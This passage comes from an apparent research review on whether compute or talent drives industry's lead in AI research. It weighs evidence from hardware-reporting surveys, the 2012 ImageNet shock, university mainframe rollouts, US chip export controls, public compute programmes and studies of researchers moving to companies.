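Most papers report too little about their hardware to be included in these comparisons. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected named both the chip and the number of chips, and about 16.5% of those that Hao and colleagues examined gave a number of GPUs. Chen and colleagues found that the type of organisation and collaboration did little to predict which papers reported their hardware once they accounted for year, conference and topic. That makes a large bias between the sectors less likely, but it cannot show whether unusually large projects omit these details more often.

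Hao and colleagues checked the published numbers by surveying 229 first authors about 312 papers. They could compare the answers with the text for 140 of these papers. The authors had used more GPUs than they reported in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%, and the numbers matched in the rest. Some authors said they had run experiments that they left out of the paper. Published figures therefore omit some of the compute used for experiments.

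Even an accurate count of GPUs leaves out how long they ran. Eight GPUs running for three months perform about 2,000 times as many operations as they do in one hour, but both runs get the same capability score. A study may also need no GPUs of its own because it uses a company's model over the internet, and the paper may not mention the company's hardware.

Errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. In the simplest case, the slope that a regression finds is

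$$\beta_{\text{found}} = \beta_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\text{variance of true compute}}{\text{variance of true compute} + \text{variance of the error}}$$

Both variances here refer to compute on a logarithmic scale. If the errors varied as much as true compute, the estimated slope would be half the true slope, and the real difference for ten times the compute would be about 7 percentile points instead of 3.5. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to a project's compute or citations, and nobody has measured the errors well enough to make the correction properly.

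Selection by reviewers could have a similar effect. If teams with little hardware need better ideas to get their papers accepted, their accepted papers will be unusually good, and hardware will seem to matter less than it does. ICLR is the only one of the eight conferences that releases its rejected papers, and Hao and colleagues compared these with the accepted ones. The rejected papers used somewhat less hardware on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Selection on hardware therefore seems weak there, though the comparison included only 613 rejected or withdrawn papers.

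### Researchers who choose questions to fit their budget

Comparing papers on the same topic can't show whether compute limits which topics people can work on. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70% to 80% of academics used GPUs for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch on broad data, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Most respondents said they would run kinds of experiments that need more compute if they had the hardware.

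Khandelwal and colleagues describe what the field may lose when few groups can repeat expensive work. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, to its training objective. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that they had given the objective too much credit. Such experiments might have come sooner if more groups had been able to afford them.

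Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this kind of sorting across entire topics. They counted words that suggest heavy use of compute, such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Where the use of these words rose by 10%, the share of papers from academic-only teams fell by 1.73%. The decline was steeper in language modelling, at 2.76%, and in machine translation, at 2.18%. Use of the words grew by 33% in industry abstracts, compared with 18% in academic ones.

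We would expect this pattern if rising costs pushed academics out of a topic, but it could also arise without any such push. Suppose papers with company authors use these words one and a half times as often as academic-only papers, and neither group changes how it writes. If the company group's share of a topic grew from 20% to 40%, the academic-only share would fall from 80% to 60% and the average use of the words would rise by 9%. The regression would then link compute words to a decline in the academic-only share even if nobody needed more compute than before.

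The choice of words adds to the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues took abstracts describing models trained with at least 10^19 FLOP and picked common words that they expected to go with heavy computing. Their list includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "Gshard", the names of company models or tools. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list. This answers the worry about particular words, but companies may still simply write about scale more often. The academic-only share also falls when academics begin to work with companies, even if they keep working on the same topic.

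Another way to find out whether compute limits researchers is to ask them. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed 410 complete and 123 partial responses to a CSET survey of AI researchers in the United States. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry. The survey took place mainly in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

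When asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% of respondents rated talent, skills or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their project's budget had doubled, about half would have spent the extra money first on hiring people and about a fifth on compute. About 76% had revised a project at least sometimes in the past two years because they had too little compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

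Academics had spent less money than company researchers on compute for their most demanding project, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. This result is compatible with the fivefold gap at NeurIPS because equal GPU-hours can represent very different amounts of compute. An hour on an A100 provides more than four times as many operations as an hour on an RTX 3090, and academics may have used cheaper chips, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. Academics were also more likely to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

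According to CSET, the researchers who already used the most compute worried most about not having enough, and they chose it more often than others as their first priority for extra money. This suggests that compute is the binding constraint in only some areas of AI research, so an average over the whole field depends on how many researchers work in each area.

That mix has changed since the survey. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models rose from about 2% of accepted papers at the eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The same survey might find more concern about compute today. The newer surveys by Khandelwal and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues covered the hardware researchers use, so they cannot show whether researchers would still rank talent so far ahead.

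### The projects that conferences rarely include

The results are consistent when typical projects are separated from the largest ones. Among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues studied, the median number of GPUs was 4, but the average was 46 and the standard deviation was 933. Roughly 1,000 papers included a GPU count, so a single paper with about 30,000 GPUs would be enough to produce that standard deviation and would account for more than half of the average. Such a count could come from one giant project or from a mistake by the language model used to read the papers. Either way, the average number of GPUs can differ greatly between sectors even when their typical papers use the same amount of hardware.

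Most of the papers in these studies used a narrow range of hardware. Chen and colleagues found that only 11.7% of the 2025 language-processing papers that gave a number of GPUs used nine or more. The companies with the most compute also have reasons to publish their largest projects as technical reports or keep the details secret, and the conference studies leave such projects out.

Even if companies published everything, small samples of papers would often miss the largest projects. If one paper in 1,000 came from a project at the largest scale, a random sample of 519 papers would contain none of them about 60% of the time. Lists of models cover these projects better. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for the largest model that an academic-led team had trained on unlabelled data, the approach behind language models, and found ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers used supercomputers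 at a US national laboratory, but they used less than 1% of the compute that went into training industry's largest model.

Citations have a similar problem, because landmark papers are as rare as research projects with giant clusters. The foundation-model papers had a median of 8 citations and an average of 40. A percentile rank puts a paper with a few hundred citations close to one that changes the field, and a regression on these ranks mostly measures the differences between ordinary papers and slightly better ones.

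Applying the regression to the largest companies would therefore mean extrapolating far beyond its data. If every tenfold increase in hardware added 3.5 percentile points, a team with 4,000 GPUs instead of four would gain about 11 points, moving a paper from the middle of its field to the 61st percentile. Nobody has enough papers at that scale to check this prediction. Even if it were correct, we would still not know how much the extra GPUs raise the chance of finding something like the Transformer.

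## Using sudden changes in access to computing power

It is hard to separate the effects of compute and talent, even with very large datasets, because capable researchers tend to attract better equipment. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) studied more than five million publications and found that papers combining AI with a supercomputer had a 16% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused, compared with about 5% for papers that used neither. They adjusted for the authors' affiliations and earlier citations, but warn that more capable researchers or elite institutions may have adopted the tools first.

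A sudden change in access offers a better test, because one can compare the same researchers before and after it. Their results may also change for other reasons, so the usual method subtracts the change in a group that the event did not affect:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{affected}} - (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{unaffected}}$$

Suppose a lab that receives new GPUs goes from 10 papers a year to 16, while a similar lab without them goes from 10 to 13. The estimated effect of the GPUs is three papers a year. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

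A sudden change in access to computing power shows the effect of compute only if three conditions hold. The researchers must not have caused the change, since a lab that buys GPUs to pursue a promising idea might have published more anyway. The comparison group must have been on a similar path before the change and must not be affected by it. Nothing else that influences results can change at the same time. If a lab got new GPUs, hired two engineers and then published three more papers, nobody could tell how many of those papers came from the hardware.

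### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The best-known attempt at such a test uses AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained the network on two consumer graphics cards (GPUs) in under a week. Ahmed and Wahed argue that hardly anyone expected the win. In 2009 researchers had described such networks as too slow for large-scale use, and the contest's organiser called the result unexpected. Companies and universities therefore had little chance to prepare for the sudden popularity of GPUs.

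Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI, which deep learning transformed. The other 47, used for comparison, covered subjects such as mobile computing and the theory of algorithms. They counted a paper once for each group that had at least one author on it.

A simple difference-in-differences estimate would need the two kinds of conference to have followed parallel trends before 2012, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They used a more flexible method, the generalised synthetic control, which predicts how many papers a group would have published at conference *i* in year *t* if the shock had not happened:

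$$\hat{Y}_{it}(0) = x_{it}'\beta + \lambda_i' f_t + \alpha_i + \eta_t$$

Here *α* is a fixed level for each conference, *η* is a change common to all conferences in a given year, and *x* is the conference's total number of papers. Hidden trends are represented by *f*, and *λ* is how strongly they affect each conference. The method estimates the trends from the non-AI conferences, then uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how closely it followed them. The effect of the shock is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number, averaged over the ten AI conferences and the years from 2012 onward.

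| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the prediction | The same, with each paper divided among its authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51 to 100 | +4.2, but possibly zero | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101 to 200 | −0.1, but possibly zero | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
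| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Two checks make it less likely that the method finds effects where none exist. Ahmed and Wahed applied it to two software engineering conferences, where deep learning should have changed little, and found no effect. They also tested 2009 as a false date for the shock and again found no effect.

The negative numbers mean that lower-ranked universities lost share in a fast-growing field, not that they published less than before. The model accounts for the size of the conference, and in it universities ranked 201 to 300 gain about 12.6 papers for every 100 the conference adds. If a conference grew by 500 papers, these universities would gain 63 from its growth alone, so a shortfall of 14 would still leave them with 49 more than before.

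The comparison group may also have been affected. A company that moved researchers from databases to deep learning, for example, would publish less at database conferences and more at AI ones, and the method would count the move twice. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that this could inflate their estimates for the later years. They reply that companies have generally been publishing less research, so their growing output in AI goes against the trend. But a company could publish less overall and still move much of its remaining research into AI.

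### What else changed in 2012

The larger difficulty is that the contest itself did not change anyone's access to GPUs. AlexNet showed that hardware, large labelled datasets and people who knew how to train deep networks were all more valuable than people had thought. Large technology companies were well placed in all three, and in the following years they bought start-ups and hired professors. The shock therefore supports the claim that deep learning changed who publishes AI research, but gives much weaker support to the claim that compute was the reason.

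The timing fits both explanations. Technology companies published only slightly more papers than predicted until about 2014, but the gap then grew to around 180 papers per conference by 2019. Ahmed and Wahed point out that this growth matches the spread of training on many GPUs and, from 2016, of specialised AI chips. Over the same years, companies also had time to recruit, build datasets and find profitable uses for deep learning.

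Compute alone does not easily explain why elite universities gained almost as much as the technology companies. The universities had strong researchers but, according to Ahmed and Wahed, lacked the companies' hardware and data. The size of their gain is uncertain, however, because it falls from 40 papers to 19 when Ahmed and Wahed use the US News university ranking instead of the QS ranking.

Much of the elite universities' gain also came from working with companies. Papers that companies wrote with universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by only 8. Joint papers with top-50 universities account for 26 of the increase, which is about two thirds of those universities' gain. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that companies contributed compute and data in exchange for the universities' expertise. If so, the elite universities' success suggests that skilled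 researchers could get access to hardware through a partner, not that they could do without it. It also suggests that weaker universities had less to offer in return.

Large companies outside the technology industry could have afforded GPUs as easily as many technology companies, yet their presence at AI conferences did not change noticeably (−0.9 papers). Money for hardware was evidently not enough without the staff, the data or a reason to publish in AI.

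To examine the role of compute more directly, Ahmed and Wahed combined OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute behind the best-known AI models with an indicator for AI conferences after 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in compute was associated with 29 more papers a year per conference for companies, but only 4 more for top-50 universities. This result adds little evidence, because the measure has a single value for each year and does not record how much compute any group used. Anything else that rose steeply after 2012, such as salaries for AI researchers, could have produced a similar pattern.

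Their analysis of the words used in abstracts is somewhat better evidence. At one major AI conference from 2012 to 2018, large technology companies and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often than lower-ranked universities, which wrote more about computational cost and older methods that need less computing power. A shortage of data or talent would not obviously make researchers more concerned with computational cost. But researchers who had never learned to train deep networks would also have kept to the older methods.

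### The arrival of mainframes at universities

Economists have found a cleaner change in access in an earlier period. The working paper *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traced 2,200 computer installations at 184 US universities. The first machines arrived in the early 1950s, and by 1969 every research-intensive university had one.

Similar universities often got their first computer years apart, for reasons that had little to do with their research. The UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million in today's money. New York University got one in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago waited until 1958, when the manufacturer donated one. Researchers could rarely use a machine elsewhere, though some at Oregon State travelled to Los Angeles to debug their programs.

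A university that acquired a computer may also have been growing richer in general, which would break the rule that nothing else changes. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore added a comparison between subjects within each university. They measured how often papers in each subject mentioned manual or mechanical calculation between 1940 and 1944, before digital computers existed. Subjects above the median for their broad area, such as the physical sciences, counted as exposed. The estimate is then a triple difference:

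$$\text{effect} = \Delta(\text{exposed} - \text{unexposed})_{\text{with computer}} - \Delta(\text{exposed} - \text{unexposed})_{\text{still without}}$$

where Δ is the change since the year before installation. A grant that helped the whole university equally would raise both kinds of subject and cancel out. So would a national boom in a calculation-heavy subject, since it would also reach the universities still waiting for a computer. A bias would remain if the universities that got computers early also received extra money specifically for their calculation-heavy subjects.

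| Ten years after installation, exposed subjects compared with unexposed | Physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | +15% | +10% |
| Citations per paper | +22% | +32% |

The results for the life and health sciences were too noisy to interpret. Early reliance on calculation poorly predicted which of those subjects later adopted computers.

The study also shows that simply comparing computer users with non-users would have been misleading. Researchers who mentioned computers in their papers received 4.3 times as many citations over their careers as similar researchers who didn't, and part of this advantage existed before their universities had a computer. Career citations and citations per paper measure different things, but computers alone clearly don't explain a gap that large.

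Aldighieri and Malpassi compared universities subject by subject and found that publications rose by about 31% in subjects near the top of the scale for early calculation and by about 17% in those near the bottom. They count the 17% as part of the computer's benefit, but it could also include general growth at the universities that bought computers. The difference between the two figures is therefore safer evidence of the computer's effect.

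A weakness of the ten-year figures is that they rely on universities that installed a computer in the 1950s. The last universities adopted in 1969, so only those early adopters can be observed for ten years alongside universities that still had none. By then the comparison group consists of late adopters, which may have been developing differently anyway.

### From mainframes to AI research

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that researchers lacked tools rather than ideas. In 1922, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson set out how to forecast the weather by calculation, but nobody could do the sums fast enough until 1950. AI was in a similar position in 2012, because neural networks were already decades old when GPUs made them practical. The mainframe study makes it more plausible that a shortage of compute can be the main thing holding a science back, and that easing the shortage can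 bring results within a few years.

After getting a computer, universities shifted towards simulation and papers on methods, especially algorithms and numerical techniques. Access to computers seems to have led people to invent better ways of using them, which is close to the compute-gating claim about AI.

However, the universities went from no digital computer to one, and the ENIAC of 1946 was already about 1,000 times faster than earlier machines. An academic who goes from four GPUs to forty is getting more of a tool they already have. The most valuable uses of a new tool probably come first, so the effect of a first computer may not help much in predicting the effect of a larger one.

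Nor do the results convert into an elasticity that would suit AI. In the physical sciences, 15% more papers with 22% more citations each make about 40% more citations in total. If compute had risen a thousandfold, the elasticity would be

$$\frac{\ln 1.40}{\ln 1000} \approx 0.05$$

which looks tiny. But most researchers in the exposed subjects never touched the computer, while those who did shared it with the whole campus, and the estimate leaves out the gains in unexposed subjects. Nobody knows how much compute the average researcher gained, so the true figure could be several times larger.

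The number of papers in the most-cited 1% of their subject rose by only about 2% in the exposed physical sciences. This count is the study's closest measure of landmark results, but the average change is hard to interpret because such papers are so rare that many subjects at many universities would have had none in a given year.

### Chinese companies under chip controls

Chinese AI companies help separate the effects of being a company from those of having the most compute, which usually go together in the compute divide. Like American companies, they have commercial goals, private data and experienced engineers. But the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, causing a shortage that the companies did not choose.

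*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 chip. V3 is a general language model, and R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with the earlier restrictions. It does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so engineers have to work harder to use many H800s together.

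DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says the full training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Harvard's Kempner cluster could complete a run of that size in about 100 days if all its chips matched the H800. At least one university institute therefore has enough computing power for such a run, though it would have to stop all its other work. The 2.8 million hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and failed experiments, where a university would probably fall further behind. Even so, the computing power needed for the final run can't by itself explain why no university produced V3.

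Chinese companies have also continued to produce many notable models, the usual measure of output. Stanford HAI credited China with 30 for 2025, and most of these must have come from companies, since industry produced nearly all of that year's list. Companies can evidently make many notable models without having the most compute. This does not show that they could do so with a university's compute, because a large Chinese company still has far more than a typical academic lab.

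In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. A simple calculation helps to judge such a lag. If performance depended only on training compute, and the leaders doubled theirs every six months, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about 20 months behind:

$$6 \times \log_2 10 \approx 20$$

A shorter lag would mean that the gap in compute was smaller than tenfold or that something else made up for it, such as better methods or imitation. A trailing company can read the leaders' papers and study their models before it decides what to train. The lag in performance is therefore weak evidence of who would have found the methods first.

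The chip controls have serious flaws as an experiment. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and interest in language models jumped everywhere. The Chinese government was also promoting AI and open-source software. No group of Chinese companies escaped the controls and could serve as a comparison.

Jin and colleagues instead compare Chinese developers with American ones. Around major US policy events, the number of times developers copied a language-model project to build on it rose by 0.143 per project per week in China and by 0.012 in the United States. These counts measure interest in open software but don't directly measure discoveries.

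More relevant here, Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on saving compute after the 2022 controls, such as by compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. They present this as an association. If the controls did cause the shift, a shortage of compute can encourage one type of algorithmic innovation while holding back others that need large experiments. A count of all new methods might then change little even if the mix of methods changed a lot.

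### Public computing programmes

Governments now give compute to researchers directly, which could provide a much better test. The case for the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) rests on the claim, made in the NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023), that wider access can lead to ideas that would not otherwise appear. The pilot that followed has supported about 900 teams, not all of them looking for new AI methods. One team, led by Aldighieri and Malpassi, used the pilot's AI hardware to study the history of mainframes.

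The number of teams measures the programme's reach. Estimating its effect also requires knowing what those teams would have done without it. The closest available evidence is the later work of similar teams that applied but were rejected.

The British equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which began with £250 million for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government promises over £1 billion more to expand it twentyfold by 2030. According to a contract notice on the procurement site Contracts Finder (2025), the programme's evaluators were to establish, among other things, whether it had increased scientific output.

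In November 2026, the government published the baseline evaluation, by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon 2026) reports that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the machines. About two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access.

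These answers show that users valued the compute, but they are weak evidence that it caused discoveries. Users who received a scarce resource for free have some reason to praise it, and a project that succeeded on Isambard-AI might also have succeeded, more slowly, on a smaller machine. The survey covered only users, so they can't be compared with teams that didn't get access.

Such teams may have been hard to find. According to Salmon, AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the evaluation period. A programme that can serve nearly everyone creates no rejected group for comparison, which makes its effects harder to measure.

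Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications from start-ups in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Dawn has 1,024 GPUs and Isambard-AI has 5,448, so together they can supply at most about 57 million GPU-hours a year. Some applicants will therefore get less computing time than they requested, or none.

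### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

When a programme scores applicants for compute and accepts those above a fixed mark, the teams just above and just below the mark should be nearly alike. If the mark were 70 points, a team with 71 would differ little from a team with 69 in talent or ambition, but only the first would get the compute. A jump in later results at the mark would therefore be good evidence that the compute had an effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

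Comparing accepted and rejected teams with similar scores requires a ranked competition, which suits some AIRR routes better than others. The government page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists two routes with no closing date, Rapid Access and Gateway, and one, Innovator, whose round closed in January 2026. A round with a deadline is more likely to have a common cut-off because its applications compete with one another. The programme would have to keep the scores and follow the rejected teams for several years.

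To isolate the effect of compute, a comparison must also use winners who gained only compute. Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets* describes a fund that both invests in start-ups and gives them access to AIRR, so a study of that fund would have to leave out companies that also received money. One of the fund's four selection criteria is a material need for compute, so the effect of access would probably be larger among its applicants than among AI researchers in general.

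Rejected teams may find hardware elsewhere. Salmon cites a survey by the consultancy Technopolis in which national facilities supplied just under a third of academics' advanced computing. The analysis should therefore divide the jump in output at the cut-off by the jump in the compute that teams actually used:

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\ln Y_{\text{above}} - \ln Y_{\text{below}}}{\ln K_{\text{above}} - \ln K_{\text{below}}}$$

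If teams just above the cut-off had three times the compute of those just below and produced 12% more, the elasticity would be about 0.1. If the teams on both sides were also equal in size and skill, it would be an estimate of *γ* in the production function, at least for academic projects of that size.

Landmark results are so rare that the number of teams would be a serious obstacle. Suppose that a grant made a paper 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in the most-cited tenth, the difference that Chen and colleagues found for ten times the hardware. Suppose also that 10% of papers from rejected teams reached that level, and that each team wrote one paper. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need

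$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.138 \times 0.862)}{0.038^2} \approx 1{,}130$$

teams on each side. That is more than all the teams in the NAIRR pilot, and a cut-off design can use only the applicants near the line. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the chance of a top-1% paper, the study would need about 7,700 teams on each side.

Programmes could make better use of their applicants by drawing lots among all who are good enough to fund, or by giving the winners access at randomly chosen dates, much as universities once received mainframes at different times. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which the UK government published, discusses such experimental methods before the alternatives. Evaluators could also measure something more common than a landmark, such as how much a team's new method improves on the previous best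 at equal compute. That would test for algorithmic innovation directly, and each team could contribute several results.

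## Testing whether industry's lead comes from hiring the talent

Until someone runs an experiment like that, we can also try to separate the effects of compute and talent by studying researchers who change jobs. According to the talent explanation, companies lead because they hired the people who would have produced the landmark results anywhere. If so, someone who would have made one major discovery in ten years at a university would also make one in ten years at Google.

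If industry leads because it hired the talent, companies should have hired the strongest researchers before their share of landmarks rose. Researchers who move to companies should keep producing important results at about the same rate. If a lack of compute had been holding them back at universities, that rate should rise instead. Universities should lose the landmarks those researchers would have produced, while the researchers who stayed should do about as well as before.

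### Who moved to companies

The most detailed evidence comes from US Census Bureau records of jobs and pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched these records to people who had published papers and followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. It counted people as AI researchers if they published most often on AI or a closely related field. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, and the data leave out company researchers who never published.

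Industry and academic pay diverged most among top earners. In 2021, an industry researcher needed about $1.94 million a year to be among the best-paid 1%, while an academic needed $392,000 (both in 2015 dollars). This gap of about $1.5 million was five times the gap in 2001. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only 75%. These figures compare different people, so they don't show what a particular professor would gain by leaving. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that pay rose by 63% for academics who moved to industry, relative to those who moved between universities.

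The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. In 2021, 6.6% of those under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of older researchers.

However, the number of AI researchers in universities also grew, from about 8,200 around 2010 to 12,000 around 2020 in the Census data, while the number in industry grew from about 12,000 to 22,500. For every 100 researchers in industry, there were 68 in universities at the start of the decade and 53 at the end. Over roughly the same period, academia's share of the notable models that used the most compute fell from about 65% to 10%, so the ratio of academic models to all others fell about seventeenfold. The list of notable models favours companies, but even with a fairer list, headcounts alone could not explain such a fall. If hiring talent explains industry's lead, then it must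 be because companies hired a small number of exceptional people.

There is good evidence that the largest companies hired selectively. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used online career profiles to follow about 150,000 computer scientists who had published at conferences. Before moving, those who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM had published almost twice as many papers at the main AI conferences as those who took tenure-track jobs, the university posts that can become permanent.

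New graduates show the same shift. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, 39% worked in industry three years later, compared with 53% of those who finished in 2020. The share at the six large companies rose from 5% to 11%, and the share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26% to 15%. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a higher figure from earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, in which 70% of new PhDs went directly into industry. The 53% covers computer scientists of all kinds, so the two figures need not conflict. Neither figure covers people who graduated in the past few years.

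People who want a company job may also be more likely to write AI papers, which would make companies look more selective than they are. To account for this, Miserocchi and colleagues studied authors who first submitted a paper to the AI conference ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors whose reviews, ages and careers were similar to those of accepted authors. An acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two or three. For students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points. Luck plays a part in decisions on borderline papers, so this is fairly strong evidence that large companies use publications to find and recruit talented people.

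Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, published on Schneier on Security, reports that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to leave as average researchers with ten years' experience. The two groups differ in both age and reputation, and age alone makes a large difference in the Census data.

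The typical academic who left for industry was not a top researcher. In the Census data, those who left had been publishing about 2.1 papers a year, compared with 3.4 for those who moved to another university, and had been earning about 37% less. Many were probably in junior posts. The data also define industry broadly, so they include people who went to much less selective employers than Google.

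Most researchers who leave universities for companies are young, so their records are weak evidence of what they would have gone on to do. Someone who joins a company at 28 may not have had time to make a major discovery. Employers can also see signs of promise that don't show up in a publication count, so adjusting for earlier papers removes only part of the difference in talent.

### What they produced afterwards

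Researchers who joined companies published much less afterward. The two main studies compare them with other people who changed jobs, on the reasoning that people who move differ from people who stay.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Movers | US academics who left for any employer outside higher education | Computer scientists who joined one of six large technology companies |
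| Comparison group | Academics who moved to another university | Computer scientists who took tenure-track jobs |
| Time after the move | Three years | Five years |
| Change in papers per year, relative to the comparison group | −64% | −57% overall, −46% in AI and −65% in other computer science |

Akcigit and colleagues compared people of the same age and field in the same year. They left out the year just before each move, when a job search might have disrupted someone's work. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes the estimate more credible.

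The other comparison is less reliable, because people who later joined the six companies had been increasing their output faster than the others. Some of the later fall was a return to normal if they were working unusually hard to get hired, but the true loss is larger than the estimate if they would have kept improving at a university. With this caveat, Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because researchers move to the six companies.

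The evidence on the quality of the remaining papers is mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues found that movers became relatively more likely to write AI papers in the most-cited tenth. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that movers' research tended to become less novel and have less impact. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, an earlier paper by Jurowetzki and different co-authors (2021) found only a temporary increase in citations.

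A temporary increase would make sense if researchers arrived with a stock of ideas and finally had the hardware to try them, or if papers from a famous company attracted more attention for a while.

The increase in highly cited AI papers may also come from how Miserocchi and colleagues measured it, since they counted only years in which a researcher's papers received at least one citation. Suppose a professor publishes cited work in eight years out of ten, and in two of those years the work reaches the most-cited tenth, for a success rate of 25%. If the same person worked at a company and published in only five years, including the two best, the rate would be 40% with the same two successes. A company that releases only its researchers' strongest work would produce this pattern even if its compute did not help them.

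None of these studies directly tests the talent explanation's prediction, because none counts each mover's landmark results before and after the move. Highly cited papers are the closest substitute, and the studies' findings on them conflict.

### Whether fewer papers count against compute

Researchers published less after joining companies with far more hardware, but this may not be evidence against the compute-gating claim, because papers measure only what researchers make public. Company work may instead go into patents or products, or stay secret.

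Patents account for a small part of the missing output. Akcigit and colleagues found that movers' patents rose by 530%, but from an average of only 0.06 a year. Movers therefore gained about 0.32 patents a year on average and lost about 1.35 papers, or roughly one patent gained for every four papers lost. Even after the increase, only about one mover in ten obtained a patent in a given year. However, a patent and a paper can differ greatly in importance, and companies can use a new method without patenting it.

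The pattern across subjects suggests that employers' priorities explain much of the fall in movers' papers. Movers published less in software engineering and programming languages, where a lack of GPUs was seldom the main obstacle, and their papers outside AI fell more than their AI papers. The usefulness of compute, whether great or small, seems unlikely to have caused a fall in all these subjects.

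Within AI, publishing fell least in language processing. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that compute and private data gave companies an advantage there, but call this speculation. Another possible explanation is that companies were still fairly open about language research during the period the career data cover, which ends in 2023. Google published the Transformer, for example.

The fall in publishing is therefore weak evidence against the compute explanation, and it counts against the talent explanation in a similar way. If the results had moved with the people, we would expect many of the papers to have moved too. The talent explanation therefore also has to assume that much of the work continued unpublished.

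Pay is some evidence of the value of this hidden work, because companies would not offer such large increases without expecting something in return. But they also pay researchers to improve advertising systems and make data centres cheaper, so a researcher can be worth a high salary without discovering anything other scientists would call a landmark.

### The universities they left

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), the best-known study of how faculty departures affect universities, examines AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. It measures the effect on start-ups rather than discoveries. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning. Further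 tests made it unlikely that local economic trouble or a general decline at the university explained the effect.

Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that students learned less about AI. The timing supports this. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises early results in which the effect was largest when tenured professors had left four to six years before the students graduated. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* reports that the effect was strongest among students who arrived after the professor had left, and stronger for PhD students than for others.

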